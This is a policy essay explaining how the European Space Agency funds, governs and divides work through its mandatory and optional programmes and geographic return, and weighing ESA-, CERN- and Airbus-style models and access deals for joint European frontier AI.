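# The European Space Agency as a model for joint European frontier AI

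## How the European Space Agency raises money, decides and shares out work

Twenty-three European states fund space programmes together through the European Space Agency (ESA). Some people want Europe to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, in a similar way. Could ESA's rules for raising money, making decisions and sharing out work serve a joint European AI effort?

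ESA is an intergovernmental organisation that states created by treaty and control through their delegates. It runs science missions, develops weather and navigation satellites and pays for the Ariane rockets, contracting most of the work out to industry. Its 2026 budget is €8.26 billion, about two-thirds of it from member states (Forrester, 2026, *ESA: 2026 Budget rises 7.6%*). Every member pays into a fairly small common programme, but most of the money goes into larger programmes that each state can choose whether to join. Firms in each state can expect contracts roughly in proportion to what their government has paid.

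### From two organisations to one

The idea of a joint space body came from physicists. In the late 1950s Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian who had helped to found CERN, Europe's shared particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, began to argue for a "CERN for space". He wanted a scientific organisation with no military ties, and ESA's treaty keeps that limit in the phrase "exclusively peaceful purposes". Governments also had a strategic motive. Michael Gleason, a space-policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation in the United States, writes that they expected to remain junior partners of the Americans permanently unless they had their own space capabilities. The present case for AI sovereignty, the ability to use and develop AI without relying on foreign suppliers who could cut it off, is much the same.

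Governments split Amaldi's idea between two organisations. In 1962 they set up the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build a rocket, and in 1964 the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) to build scientific satellites. ESRO got its satellites into orbit on American rockets, but ELDO never managed an orbital launch. Its rocket, Europa, had a British first stage, a French second stage and a West German third stage, and each government ran the contracts for its own piece. ELDO's secretariat had little power over any of them, so nobody was fully in charge of making the stages work together. Costs rose, Britain pulled back from the project at the end of the 1960s, and after another failed flight in November 1971 the remaining governments gave up on Europa.

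The decision to merge ELDO and ESRO into one agency dates from December 1972, according to the preamble in the United Nations' *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1983). Ten states signed that Convention on 30 May 1975. ESA began operating that year, but the Convention took legal force only on 30 October 1980, when France ratified it. ESA's management was stronger than ELDO's had ever been, with a single Director General who had authority over all its establishments and a staff who may not take instructions from any government.

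### The Council and the mandatory programme

The Convention and its annexes, consolidated in ESA (2010), set out the detailed rules. A Council governs the agency, and each member state has one vote in it. By default, decisions need a simple majority of the states present and voting. Adopting the annual general budget and appointing or dismissing the Director General each require two-thirds of all members. Admitting a new member requires unanimity. A state that owes more than a year's contributions loses its vote, unless two-thirds of the members accept that the arrears were beyond its control.

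Every ESA member must fund the agency's mandatory activities, which are mainly the science programme and basic work such as technology research and studies of future projects. The Council sets the total for five years at a time, by unanimous vote. Towards the end of the third year, it reviews the position and sets a new five-year total. Funding is therefore always agreed at least two years ahead, which helps scientists who need a decade to build a probe.

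Each state's share of that total is based on its average national income over the three latest years with available statistics. No state has to pay more than 25%, and the Council can temporarily reduce a poorer member's contribution. Governments cannot opt out of paying for a science mission they dislike.

Mandatory activities were at first the largest part of ESA's work. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Provenance of the ESA budget for 2016* (2017) put them at around 15% of the budget, and The Space Review's coverage of the 2025 ministerial meeting put them at about 20%. The unanimity rule probably explains part of the decline, since any one government can block an increase in the mandatory total, while an optional programme needs money only from the governments that choose to take part.

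### How states subscribe to optional programmes

An optional programme begins as a proposal to every member state. If a majority of all members agree that ESA may carry it out, each state counts as a participant unless it formally declares within three months that it is not interested. The participants then draw up a Declaration, which sets out the programme's phases, its budget (the "financial envelope"), each participant's contribution and the first binding commitment.

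Under the Convention, contributions to an optional programme also follow national income unless all the participants agree otherwise. In practice they do agree otherwise, and ESA's *Funding* page describes states as free to decide on their level of involvement. The Convention also sets a minimum, which participants can likewise waive. A state's percentage of an optional programme should be at least a quarter of its percentage of the mandatory one, so a country that pays 8% of the science budget would owe at least 2% of any optional programme it joined.

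States outside a programme have no vote on matters that concern it alone. Two-thirds of the participants must approve each annual budget. Two-thirds must also approve the start of a new phase, and those states must supply at least two-thirds of the money. This funding condition gives large payers a weight they lack elsewhere in ESA, because a state that provides more than a third of the contributions can prevent the required majority by itself. The others may still find a way to continue without it.

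A participant may withdraw during a phase because of rising costs only if the cumulative overrun exceeds 20% of the programme's financial envelope. For a €1 billion programme, that means a cost above €1.2 billion. A state that withdraws still owes its share of spending already approved for that phase. ESA owns the resulting satellites and equipment on the participants' behalf, and any member state may use ESA's inventions free of charge for its own purposes. For AI, the equivalent question would be who may use the trained model.

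Governments make most of their pledges at ministerial meetings of the Council, held about every three years. At the latest, in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025, they committed €22.3 billion, which ESA (2025) described as the largest contributions in its history, 31% above the 2022 meeting or 17% after inflation. That is about €7.4 billion a year over three years, but the average is rough because most but not all of the money covers 2026 to 2028 (de Selding, *ESA 2026 budget up 7.6% with early effect of ministerial conference*). The mandatory science programme's €3,787 million has to last five years (ESA, 2025), and spreading it over that period lowers the average to about €6.9 billion. Payments also start below the average, at roughly €5.5 billion in 2026, or two-thirds of that year's budget.

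The science programme accounts for about 17% of the Bremen total. Its increase of 3.5% a year above inflation counted as historic, which says something about how slowly the compulsory part usually grows. For the optional part, ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists what each government put into each programme. Two of them, in millions of euros, show how far the choices diverge:

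| State | Exploration (space station, Moon, Mars) | European Launcher Challenge (new private rockets) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 885.0 | 363.5 |
| Italy | 834.7 | none |
| France | 342.0 | 179.0 |
| United Kingdom | 157.3 | 144.0 |
| Spain | 134.0 | 169.0 |
| All others | 622.7 | 46.7 |
| Total | 2,975.7 | 902.2 |

Italy, the second-largest contributor to exploration, put nothing into the launcher programme. ESA sought €3,773 million for exploration and fell about a fifth short. InCubed, a much smaller scheme that co-funds commercial Earth-observation products, drew €92.6 million against a planned budget of €60 million. Spain was the only country to fund one Earth-observation component, contributing €325 million. ESA can propose a balanced package, but what it can build depends on which parts governments choose to fund.

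Governments also have a fair idea of where their money will go. France directed its whole launcher contribution to Maia, a French rocket, and Spain directed all of its contribution to Miura, a Spanish one. About 98% of Germany's went to two German rockets. In most ESA programmes, the link between what a state pays and the work its industry receives is less direct, and ESA tracks it with a formula.

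### Geographic return

Geographic return, or *juste retour*, is the rule that a state's firms should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the state pays in. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a position paper from the European space industry's trade association, describes it as a way to attract governments to invest. A finance ministry that might hesitate to send money abroad can expect most of it to come back as work for domestic companies. Critics blame the rule for high costs and for delays such as those of the Ariane 6 rocket. But ESA's Director General, Josef Aschbacher, has defended it as "a very fundamental rule", as European Spaceflight reported in *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. In *The European Space Context after ESA’s 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* (2025), he wrote that he also intends to update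 it.

ESA measures the balance with a return coefficient. Annex V of the Convention, on industrial policy, defines it as a state's percentage share of the value of all contracts awarded among the member states, divided by its percentage share of contributions:

return coefficient = share of contract value ÷ share of contributions

Under the annex, the ideal coefficient for every country is 1.0, which means exact balance. The Council sets a lower limit, which can never be below 0.8, and may revise it at each formal review.

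Take three states, A, B and C, which pay €500 million, €300 million and €200 million. Contracts total €900 million, less than the €1,000 million paid in, because ESA keeps something for its own management costs. Suppose the contracts fall out like this:

| State | Pays in | Share of contributions | Contracts won | Share of contracts | Return coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500m | 50% | €480m | 53.3% | 1.07 |
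| B | €300m | 30% | €300m | 33.3% | 1.11 |
| C | €200m | 20% | €120m | 13.3% | 0.67 |

C's coefficient is 13.3% divided by 20%, or 0.67. If the Council has set the limit at 0.9, C needs 0.9 × 20% = 18% of the contracts, which is €162 million. So €42 million of work must move to C, and because the total is fixed, it has to come from A and B. If A gives up €22 million and B €20 million, their coefficients drop to 1.02 and 1.04. At the minimum limit of 0.8, C would need €144 million, a shift of €24 million. A coefficient of 1 would take €180 million, which is still less than C paid in, because the formula compares percentage shares and the €100 million that ESA keeps does not lower any coefficient.

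ESA weights contracts by their technological interest, so a euro of advanced engineering can count for more than a euro of routine work. This makes it harder to give a country only routine work. To decide which country a firm belongs to, ESA considers the location of its registered office, decision-making centres and research centres, and where the work will take place. Participants in an optional programme can exclude it from the overall coefficient if all the original participants agree.

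Individual contracts don't have to balance. ESA works out the coefficients each quarter and adds them up over time, and the Council reviews them formally every five years, with an interim review before the end of the third year. Between reviews, a state can run a deficit and make it up later. But if a state looks likely to end below the limit, the Director General must propose a correction to the Council, and under Annex V that correction takes precedence over the agency's normal rules for placing contracts. For C, this could mean a competition open only to its own firms, or pressure on a large contractor in A to find a supplier in C. The Convention calls for free competitive bidding except where that conflicts with the other aims of industrial policy, which include a fair share for each member.

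### ESA and the European Union

ESA is not an agency of the European Union, and the EU is not a member of ESA. Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom belong to ESA but not to the EU. Seven EU states are not full members of ESA, though three of them, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia, are associate members. The EU can bind its members to decisions even when some of them disagree, as Gleason explains, but ESA has no comparable authority over the states that fund it.

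The EU and ESA still work together extensively. Under a 2004 framework agreement, the EU supplies the demand for space services and ESA supplies the engineering. ESA developed the satellites for Galileo, the EU's navigation system, and for Copernicus, its Earth-observation programme. The EU has become ESA's largest single source of money, contributing 23.4% of its 2026 budget, or about €1.9 billion, by Forrester's figures.

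Geographic return does not apply when ESA spends EU funds. ESA must then follow EU procurement rules, which are based on open competition across the Union and value for money, and Gleason notes that the EU forbids it to divide the contracts by country. ESA therefore already works under two systems. A government can expect work for its own industry when it pays ESA directly, but has no such assurance when it pays through the EU budget.

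The European Commission has proposed much higher space spending for 2028 to 2034, in a budget that member states and the European Parliament are due to settle in 2027. Gleason estimates that if the proposal passes, the EU's share of ESA's budget could rise above half, and geographic return would then apply to less than half of what ESA spends.

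## Four views on how Europe should build frontier AI together

People who want Europe to build frontier AI jointly tend to cite a joint venture that has already worked as their model. A few cite ESA. Many more cite CERN, which was also Amaldi's model when he called for a "CERN for space", and others cite the aircraft maker Airbus. A fourth camp would rather secure access to American models than spend heavily on catching up.

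ESA, CERN and Airbus differ in their basic design:

| | ESA | CERN | Airbus, 1970–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | All members for a small common programme, volunteers for the rest | All members, under a treaty | Partner companies, with government loans repayable from sales |
| Who decides | A Council of states, with only the participants voting on an optional programme | A Council with a scientific and a political delegate from each state | The partner companies |
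| Where the work happens | In firms across the member states, roughly in line with payments | At one site near Geneva | In each partner's own factories, with final assembly mainly in Toulouse |
| What comes out | Spacecraft, rockets and data | Published science | Aircraft for sale |

### An agency like ESA

At an event in Brussels, Leopold Summerer, who heads ESA's Advanced Concepts and Studies Office, made the case for copying the agency, as Dargan reported in *Europe's Moonshot Ambitions for AI*. He pointed out that Europe was not the first into space either, but its governments pooled their resources because they could do more together, and they ended up with a competitive space sector. He said there was "no good reason why we could not do something very similar" in AI. He recommended setting very ambitious goals and combining competition with cooperation. At ESA, that means governments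 pay together while firms bid against each other for the work.

Summerer did not set out a budget or rules for the idea, but ESA's own rules suggest what an AI agency would look like. Every member would pay for a modest common programme, perhaps safety research and model testing. Expensive items, such as a large data centre or training a frontier model, would be optional programmes.

The strongest argument for this design is that willing states could start without the rest. If six governments wanted to pay for a training run and the others didn't, ESA's rules would let the six go ahead and run the programme themselves once a majority of all members had agreed to let the agency take it on. In an agency of ESA's size, that majority is 12 of 23 states. The EU's seven-year budget, by comparison, needs the consent of all 27 governments.

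Countries outside the EU could also join as equals. The United Kingdom and Switzerland already vote in ESA's Council and win ESA contracts. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, favours a different legal form but explains well why these two countries matter. London and Zurich are major centres of AI research, and Britain's AI Safety Institute overcame bureaucratic obstacles quickly while the EU's AI Office was struggling to attract technical talent.

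ESA's rule on free use of its inventions would probably need to change. If the rule applied to a trained model, a government could let its neighbours pay for the model and then use it for free. The founders would have to reserve the model for participants, or at least charge everyone else for it.

The main objection to the ESA view, made by Petropoulos and colleagues, is that an intergovernmental organisation takes years to establish and AI moves too fast to wait for one. ESA was set up a little faster than this suggests and was operating about two and a half years after governments decided to create it. That is still a long time in AI, and ESA's founders could build on two existing organisations, while an AI agency would have none. ESA could not add an AI programme itself, because its Convention confines it to space. Critics would also expect the new agency to inherit ESA's geographic return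 rule, along with any drawbacks of that rule.

### One laboratory, as at CERN

Few people explicitly cite ESA as a model, and one who does, Summerer, works there. "CERN for AI" is a much more common label. Thousands of European AI scientists have used it for nearly ten years, according to Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. CEPS's *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence* lists several similar plans, including a "CERN for AI in Science" that the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed in March 2024. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a summit in Paris that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI.

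Hoos and Irgens think the Commission has taken the name without the substance. They compare the position of European AI today with that of European physics after the Second World War, when the best scientists were leaving for the United States. Twelve countries responded by founding CERN, and CAIRNE attributes its success to six features:

- A treaty between states gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
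- It is independent of industry, of individual governments and of bodies such as the Commission, and it takes only public money.
- Each member sends both a scientist and a political representative to the governing council.
- Its funding is large and secure enough for projects that last decades.
- People, money and equipment are concentrated in one place.
- Scientists come for a while and then return to universities, laboratories and companies at home.

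The last two features are connected. CERN spreads the benefits of membership through people, whereas ESA does so through contracts, so CERN can keep its machines on one site and still give every member something back. Hoos and Irgens reject the Commission's two main candidates for the title by these standards. The AI gigafactories, planned data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, would be spread across several countries. The other candidate is AI for Science, which they describe as largely a bundle of research grants. They want a coalition of EU states and like-minded countries to set up an institution that meets the standards.

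However, CERN's steady funding may suit physics better than frontier AI. A particle accelerator can produce new science for decades, while an AI chip lasts about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. A frontier AI laboratory would have to replace most of its equipment several times during the period a CERN-style budget is meant to cover, probably at rising prices, so long-term funding would help only if it also grew.

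The Centre for Future Generations has a more detailed plan under the same name. In 2024, *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. It proposed a single site for the researchers and one to five separate sites for the computers. The centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggested some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units to keep up with the leading companies by 2026. Each unit contains two AI chips, so the total of 400,000 chips is equivalent to four gigafactories of the minimum size.

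The EU, member governments and selected companies would provide most of this money at the start. Later the laboratory could earn more by licensing its models and renting out spare computing power. A board of member states would have ultimate control. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work still serves the laboratory's mission and the other on the scaling and release of models. Founding members would come from the EU, the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

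The plan's management is based more on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, than on CERN. ARPA gives individual programme directors money and wide freedom to pursue an ambitious goal for a fixed period. In the European version, a prospective director would spend three months defending a plan before the laboratory's leaders and outside experts. Successful candidates could then hire people, award grants and choose partners with little interference for five to seven years. Universities and companies across Europe would carry out some programmes, but the laboratory would keep in-house any work that is sensitive or needs a close-knit team, such as training the largest models.

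Petropoulos and colleagues would create the laboratory as a joint undertaking, a body under EU law in which the EU, states and often companies fund a programme together. They commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare the legal models of six existing institutions, including CERN and EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. A joint undertaking came out best, largely because EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. The form also allows private money, commercial products and, if the governing board agrees, paying profits to members. A joint undertaking can set its own terms of employment, which matters because American companies offer top researchers millions of dollars.

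It is less certain that a joint undertaking would use that freedom. EuroHPC chose restrictive hiring rules, and the European Court of Auditors found that it had reached only 36 staff in 2023. Petropoulos and colleagues cite this case as a warning. Countries outside the EU can take part in EuroHPC through their association with EU research programmes, but their position is less secure than Britain's in ESA. Hoos and Irgens would presumably object to the whole arrangement, because a joint undertaking depends on the Commission for its creation and this one would take money from industry.

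A concentrated laboratory also faces the political objection that most governments would be paying for jobs and expertise in other countries. The Centre for Future Generations' answer is the network of outside programmes, which would let several countries host research without breaking up the central team. This only partly meets the objection, because if every eligible founding state joined, there would be 33 members and at most six main sites. A finance minister whose country hosted none of them would have to value access to the models, or the return of trained scientists, enough to keep paying. ESA has optional programmes and geographic return because many ministers want something more tangible.

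### A jointly owned producer, as with Airbus

In August 2025, Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle proposed an "Airbus for AI", a producer of AI that several countries would own together. The emphasis is on a product that people will buy. Unlike a research laboratory, which can succeed by publishing good work, a producer has to keep its customers, and its sales show early whether it is falling behind.

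Airbus is an encouraging precedent in some ways. In the late 1960s American companies dominated the market for large airliners, and no European manufacturer was big enough to challenge them alone. French and West German firms founded Airbus in 1970, and Spanish and British partners joined over the next decade. Governments lent money for new aircraft and recovered it through a charge on each one sold, so taxpayers carried much of the early risk but shared in the proceeds if an aircraft sold well. In 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

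The Airbus partners also divided the work. British factories made the wings and German ones made much of the fuselage, and each partner kept its speciality from one aircraft to the next. ESA's geographic return instead adjusts contracts to match payments. Dividing the work by speciality still left Airbus a loose partnership of national companies until 2001, when they merged their operations into a single firm. A new AI producer could start as a single firm, with governments holding shares and managers placing the work wherever they thought best. Each government would receive dividends and influence instead of guaranteed contracts.

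But Airbus needed 33 years to overtake Boeing, in an industry where a successful aircraft sells for decades. AI models become outdated within months, and customers pay far more for the best ones. *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026), a Czech commentary on European AI strategy, cites an estimate that the market pays a hundred times as much for access to leading American models as for those of a European "fast follower". European developers earn less than 2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn between them. A European producer that stayed a year behind might therefore sell very little, however well its owners ran it. Governments could guarantee it some business by promising to buy its models, but it would then depend on public money much as a laboratory does.

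### Access without a catch-up laboratory

Some experts reject all three designs, at least as a first priority, because reaching the frontier costs so much. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. Monika Schnitzer chairs Germany's council of economic experts, and Daniel Privitera works at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin. Their senior council includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, although contributors do not necessarily endorse every part. The strategy covers both guaranteed access to foreign models and developing European ones, but concentrates on access because a successful frontier project would cost so much.

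Nič reports that they put the cost of a serious attempt to catch up at roughly €800 billion for the first three years. This is about 25 times what the Centre for Future Generations asked for in 2024, also for three years. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since the Centre wanted a laboratory devoted to trustworthy AI and expected to gain from new research methods as well as from scale. Even so, it is hard to believe both that €35 billion is enough to reach the frontier and that €800 billion is the minimum needed. Schnitzer and colleagues think that a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst option. The Centre more or less agrees, writing in *Three openings for Europe in the global AI ecosystem* that the EU must "go big or go home".

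Schnitzer and colleagues propose a "compute for access" trade. American companies are short of places where they can build and connect data centres quickly. Europe has cheap electricity in France, Scandinavia and the Iberian peninsula, and old industrial sites with large grid connections in Germany and Poland. A host country would offer a site and a fast permit. In return, the company would guarantee by contract access to its models, including those on restricted release, on the same terms that its customers at home get. If the company broke the contract, it could lose its favourable electricity supply or, in the extreme case, its chips.

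This plan also includes joint action. It aims to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say…*. An alliance of willing states would also use Europe's strengths in the supply chain as leverage, above all the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers depend on. As in ESA's optional programmes, willing states would go ahead without the rest, but they would pool their bargaining power and leave building models to others.

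Others reach a similar conclusion by looking at industry. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, has argued that Europe can raise productivity by building applications on existing models, which takes far less computing power and investment than competing at the frontier. According to his opponent Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, the policy analyst Anton Leicht sees Europe's strengths in its industrial data and engineering skill, and wants to combine them with American frontier models.

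Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls such integration a recipe for further capture by American companies. She argues that Europe would give them permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks, and become more dependent on them. Events in the spring of 2026 lend her view some support. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, first to selected American partners so that they could prepare their defences. The EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months before it was promised access. On 12 June, the American government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company temporarily switched them off for everyone.

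Grimm takes a calmer view of the June episode in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, a post he co-wrote shortly afterwards. Early reporting suggested that the American government wanted to stop all use of the model, including by Americans, and chose export controls as the quickest way to do so. Grimm and his co-author expect later restrictions to be narrower. They also argue that the United States has no more control over AI models than over the ordinary software European companies already rely on, and that protectionism and industrial policy would not solve Europe's problems.

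Their reading of American motives may be right, but the episode still exposes a weakness in "compute for access". A contract binds the company that signs it, not the company's government, which gave the order in June. A European state could retaliate by taking over the chips on its soil. That would have some value, but it would not get the withdrawn model back. The Record reported that the Commission plans contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government cuts off a model, and that it will look into buying access jointly.

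Europe could both build and buy. The European Commission's AI Office convened an expert forum that discussed both options, according to *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings EU competitiveness sovereignty and security*. A government might want a modest European laboratory as insurance and a good contract with an American company in the meantime. But the two would compete for the same electricity, chips and public money, and Schnitzer and colleagues' warning about half-hearted attempts applies to a modest laboratory.

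### Two disputes of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much dependence on the United States a European government should tolerate. But much of it depends on two questions that evidence can help answer. One is how much sharing out work by country reduces efficiency. If the loss is small, an agency like ESA looks attractive, because the promise of contracts brings in governments that would otherwise keep their money at home. If sharing out the work adds years of delay or scatters scarce researchers, the case for a single laboratory or an integrated company is much stronger.

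The second question is whether European governments can pool enough money and computing power soon enough to matter. ESA's record 2025 subscription of roughly €22 billion is about two-thirds of what the Centre for Future Generations asked for and less than 3% of Schnitzer and colleagues' estimate. The joint laboratory that seven European states launched in December 2026 has initial funding of just over €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

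## Does sharing out work by country cost too much?

Critics of geographic return broadly agree about the harm it does. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, set out the case in *The future of European competitiveness*, his 2024 report for the European Commission. He accepted that the rule had persuaded governments to put large sums into joint programmes and had helped their industries learn. But he thought it was increasingly outdated and wanted ESA to start removing it within about three years.

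Draghi described several ways the rule wastes money. Contractors build complicated supply chains because they have to buy from particular countries. Different countries maintain the same capability, though the market is too small to justify the duplication. Work goes to firms whose governments have paid, even when there are better ones elsewhere. And if a supplier performs badly, the contractor can't easily replace it with one from another country, so the whole project is delayed.

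Fabian Sedlmayr and Robert Platow add, in the Belfer Center's *Europe's Falcon Moment* (2026), that ESA's rules protect established national firms from start-ups. Their source is another think tank's policy brief, and they don't estimate the cost. They point out that the United States made 179 orbital launches in 2025 and Europe made 7. But the United States also spends about five times as much public money on space, so the gap is weak evidence against geographic return. They also complain that each national satellite network has its own interfaces and encryption. This happens because governments buy separately, which they could do just as easily if ESA had no return rule.

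Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in the CEPS task force report *Building a European Competitive Edge in Space*, conclude that the geographic return rule once held ESA's members together but now "perpetuates fragmentation". They drew on desk research and three workshops with 21 participants. Their most useful finding is that ESA takes 33 weeks on average to process a contract, against NASA's 18. That is a serious handicap, but they don't separate the effect of geographic return from that of ordinary bureaucracy. Carlo Des Dorides, who chaired the task force, used to run the EU's own space agency, which would take over some of ESA's work under the proposals.

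### The missing cost estimate

There seems to be no published estimate of what geographic return costs. A direct measure would compare the price ESA pays with the best offer it turned down because of geography. But ESA releases only data that all its members have agreed to publish, according to *European Policies and the Space Industry Value Chain* (Zervos, 2018).

Zervos explains how geographic return can weaken a contractor's responsibility for the result. Since 2012, ESA has applied the rule further down the supply chain. A company bidding to lead a large project must submit a plan showing which parts it will make and which it will buy, taking account of which countries are due work. ESA staff may sit on the boards that select subcontractors, and ESA can reject the lead contractor's choice. If a part arrives late, the contractor can fairly say that ESA helped choose who made it.

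Zervos also built a simple model of two spacecraft manufacturers, one American and one European. When both can buy parts on either side of the Atlantic, suppliers compete and the commercial price of the finished product is 51 units. When each manufacturer must use a single home supplier, the price rises to 67 and commercial sales fall by about a third. Customers tied to one supplier plausibly pay more, but the size of the effect depends on numbers Zervos chose for illustration. His model also treats Europe as one country, so it can't estimate the cost of dividing work among 23 countries. He concludes that existing research is too limited to compare ESA's system with the alternatives.

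So the case against the rule rests mostly on expert judgement and on a few well-known projects, above all the Ariane 6 rocket.

### Ariane 6

ESA started work on Ariane 6 in late 2014 and planned a first flight in 2020 (Scientific American), but the rocket first flew on 9 July 2024 (CNES, *Ariane 6*). Difficulties added more than 20% to the initial budget, according to Zavia in *Everything That Could Go Wrong Went Wrong*. The aim was to make launches 40% cheaper than on Ariane 5, according to IEDOM, the central bank's arm in France's overseas departments. But in late 2023 ESA agreed to raise the operating subsidy by €210 million, to €350 million a year (European Spaceflight, *Falcon 9 Galileo Launch Highlights Ariane 6 Failure*).

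Companies in 13 member states supply the Ariane 6 rocket, and Italy's share of the development programme is 7.7%, according to ESA's *Ariane 6* (2025). Even a single component can involve several companies. A joint venture between Italy's Avio and the French-based ArianeGroup is responsible for the solid rocket motors, and another French-Italian company, Regulus, mixes the motors' propellant in French Guiana (ESA's *Ariane 6 made in France*).

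Philippe Baptiste, then head of the French space agency CNES, named geographic return and complicated governance as the main reasons Ariane 6 missed its deadlines and price targets. He said too many decisions went back to ESA, according to European Spaceflight's summary of his interview, *CNES Boss on Damage Control for ArianeGroup on Ariane 6 Failures*. He knew the programme well, but he was also defending ArianeGroup, and French industry would probably win more work under open competition.

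ESA's own officials gave more ordinary explanations for the delays. According to SpaceNews, Daniel Neuenschwander, its head of space transportation, said in 2020 that the pandemic had slowed launch pad construction, booster tests and factory work. The pad's cryogenic arms, which help to fuel the rocket, also caused trouble. He later also cited a new power unit and slow testing (*Europe's long-awaited Ariane 6 rocket won't launch before late 2023*). When the first flight slipped into 2023, an official told de Selding that no single event was responsible (*ESA official*). Divided production may have made some of these problems harder to fix, but the officials didn't mention it in these explanations.

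Rockets built without ESA's rule were late too. The Space Review reported in 2023 that the American Vulcan, also due in 2020, had still not flown, Blue Origin's New Glenn had been long delayed, and Japan's H3 had failed on its first launch after years of delay. Ariane 6 has since had a smoother start than either American rocket. All eight of its missions up to August 2026 reached orbit, according to Ars Technica's *Europe cancels planned upgrades for Ariane 6 rocket* (2026).

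The delay is therefore weak evidence against geographic return. Ariane 6's running costs are better evidence, because parts must be moved between many sites for every launch and a manufacturer can't freely close the sites it doesn't need. Ars Technica reports that high costs make the rocket's future uncertain. But those costs have other causes too. Ariane 6 is not reusable and flies only a few times a year, so it would struggle to match the price of SpaceX's Falcon 9 wherever its parts came from. France also has a military reason to keep some of the industry at home. GRIP (2026), a Belgian peace research institute, notes that Ariane has sustained the skills and supply chain behind French nuclear missiles.

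Whatever its cause, the delay left Europe unable to reach orbit on its own for about a year, because Ariane 5 retired in 2023 and the war in Ukraine had already ended European use of Russian Soyuz rockets. So the Commission signed a €180 million deal with SpaceX to launch Galileo satellites, as The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem* reports.

### Galileo as a comparison

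Galileo is a partial test, because ESA buys the satellites under EU rules, without geographic return. Open competition let OHB, a mid-sized company from Bremen, beat the much larger Astrium, now part of Airbus, to a contract for 14 satellites in 2010. The system also works well, and Sedlmayr and Platow rate it more accurate than GPS for civilian users.

But European programmes can evidently run late even without geographic return. Galileo was no quicker than Ariane 6. The EU first hoped to have it running in 2008, but initial services began only in 2016. IRIS², the EU's planned network of communications satellites, is also falling behind schedule, according to the Belfer Center paper.

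The comparison can't show how much cheaper Ariane 6 would have been under EU rules, because building a series of similar satellites is a different job from developing a rocket. Galileo also wasn't entirely free of national bargaining. Des Dorides and colleagues record that ESA's members helped to pay for Galileo's development phases and that national agencies looked after their industries' interests. A fair test would need two similar projects bought under different rules, and Europe hasn't run one.

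### What the rule buys

The argument for geographic return is that countries would not provide the money without it. France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes, describes it in its *Rapport public annuel 2019* as part of how ESA brought willing states into the Ariane programmes. Zervos writes that ESA is virtually the only economical way into space for small countries.

The rule is also meant to develop high-technology industry in member states, as The Space Review explains, and a comparison of prices leaves this out. Governments accepted the extra expense until competitors became much cheaper. Switzerland's Beyond Gravity shows how the rule can succeed. It makes the nose cones that protect Ariane's satellites during launch, and it also sells nose cones to the American company that builds Vulcan. ESA's *Analysing the impacts of both the Ariane 5 and Vega programme* claims that launcher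 programmes gave European firms in general the skills to compete for work abroad.

ESA also cites economic returns. A study it commissioned from independent consultants estimated the value-added multiplier, a measure of a programme's wider effect on the economy, at 2.2 on average for Ariane 5 and 1.4 for the smaller Vega rocket (ESA (2016)). These figures measure the benefits of spending on rockets, not of dividing the work by country. Contracts awarded purely on merit would also have a multiplier, possibly a higher one.

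A better test is whether the rule brings in more money than it wastes. If the rule made everything 20% more expensive, ESA would need €6 billion to buy what €5 billion could buy under open competition. Dropping it would then let ESA buy more only if governments cut their contributions by less than a sixth. Nobody knows how much they would cut, but the 2025 subscriptions give reason to worry, since France and Spain gave all their launcher money to their own rockets. In a keynote, SEE Lab (2026), a space-economy research group in Milan, called the debate over the rule legitimate but urged caution, which seems right for ESA.

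### Attempts to loosen the rule

ESA's ministers agreed in 2008 to bring procurement closer to EU practice. But in 2012, new guidance on subcontractors extended geographic return further down the supply chain.

The current proposals are meant to keep the link between payment and work but make it less rigid. Under one, called "fair contribution", ESA would reverse the usual order by choosing the best suppliers first and then calculating what each government should pay. Des Dorides and colleagues also suggest letting states move contributions between related programmes, or measuring returns across a whole field of ESA's work. Torben Schütz of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, wants ESA to balance shares across its entire portfolio, as OCCAR, a European body for joint arms projects, already does. A state could then accept little work on a rocket in return for more on satellites.

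The European Launcher Challenge comes closest to putting fair contribution into practice. ESA selected five start-ups before governments pledged their money in Bremen, and the companies must reach orbit by 2027, with missions for ESA to follow until 2030. Sedlmayr and Platow consider it a useful first step but want something ten times larger. However, each company still depended largely on its home government for funding. In March 2026 Des Dorides and colleagues wrote that a wider shift towards merit was still under consideration, and ESA doesn't appear to have adopted one since.

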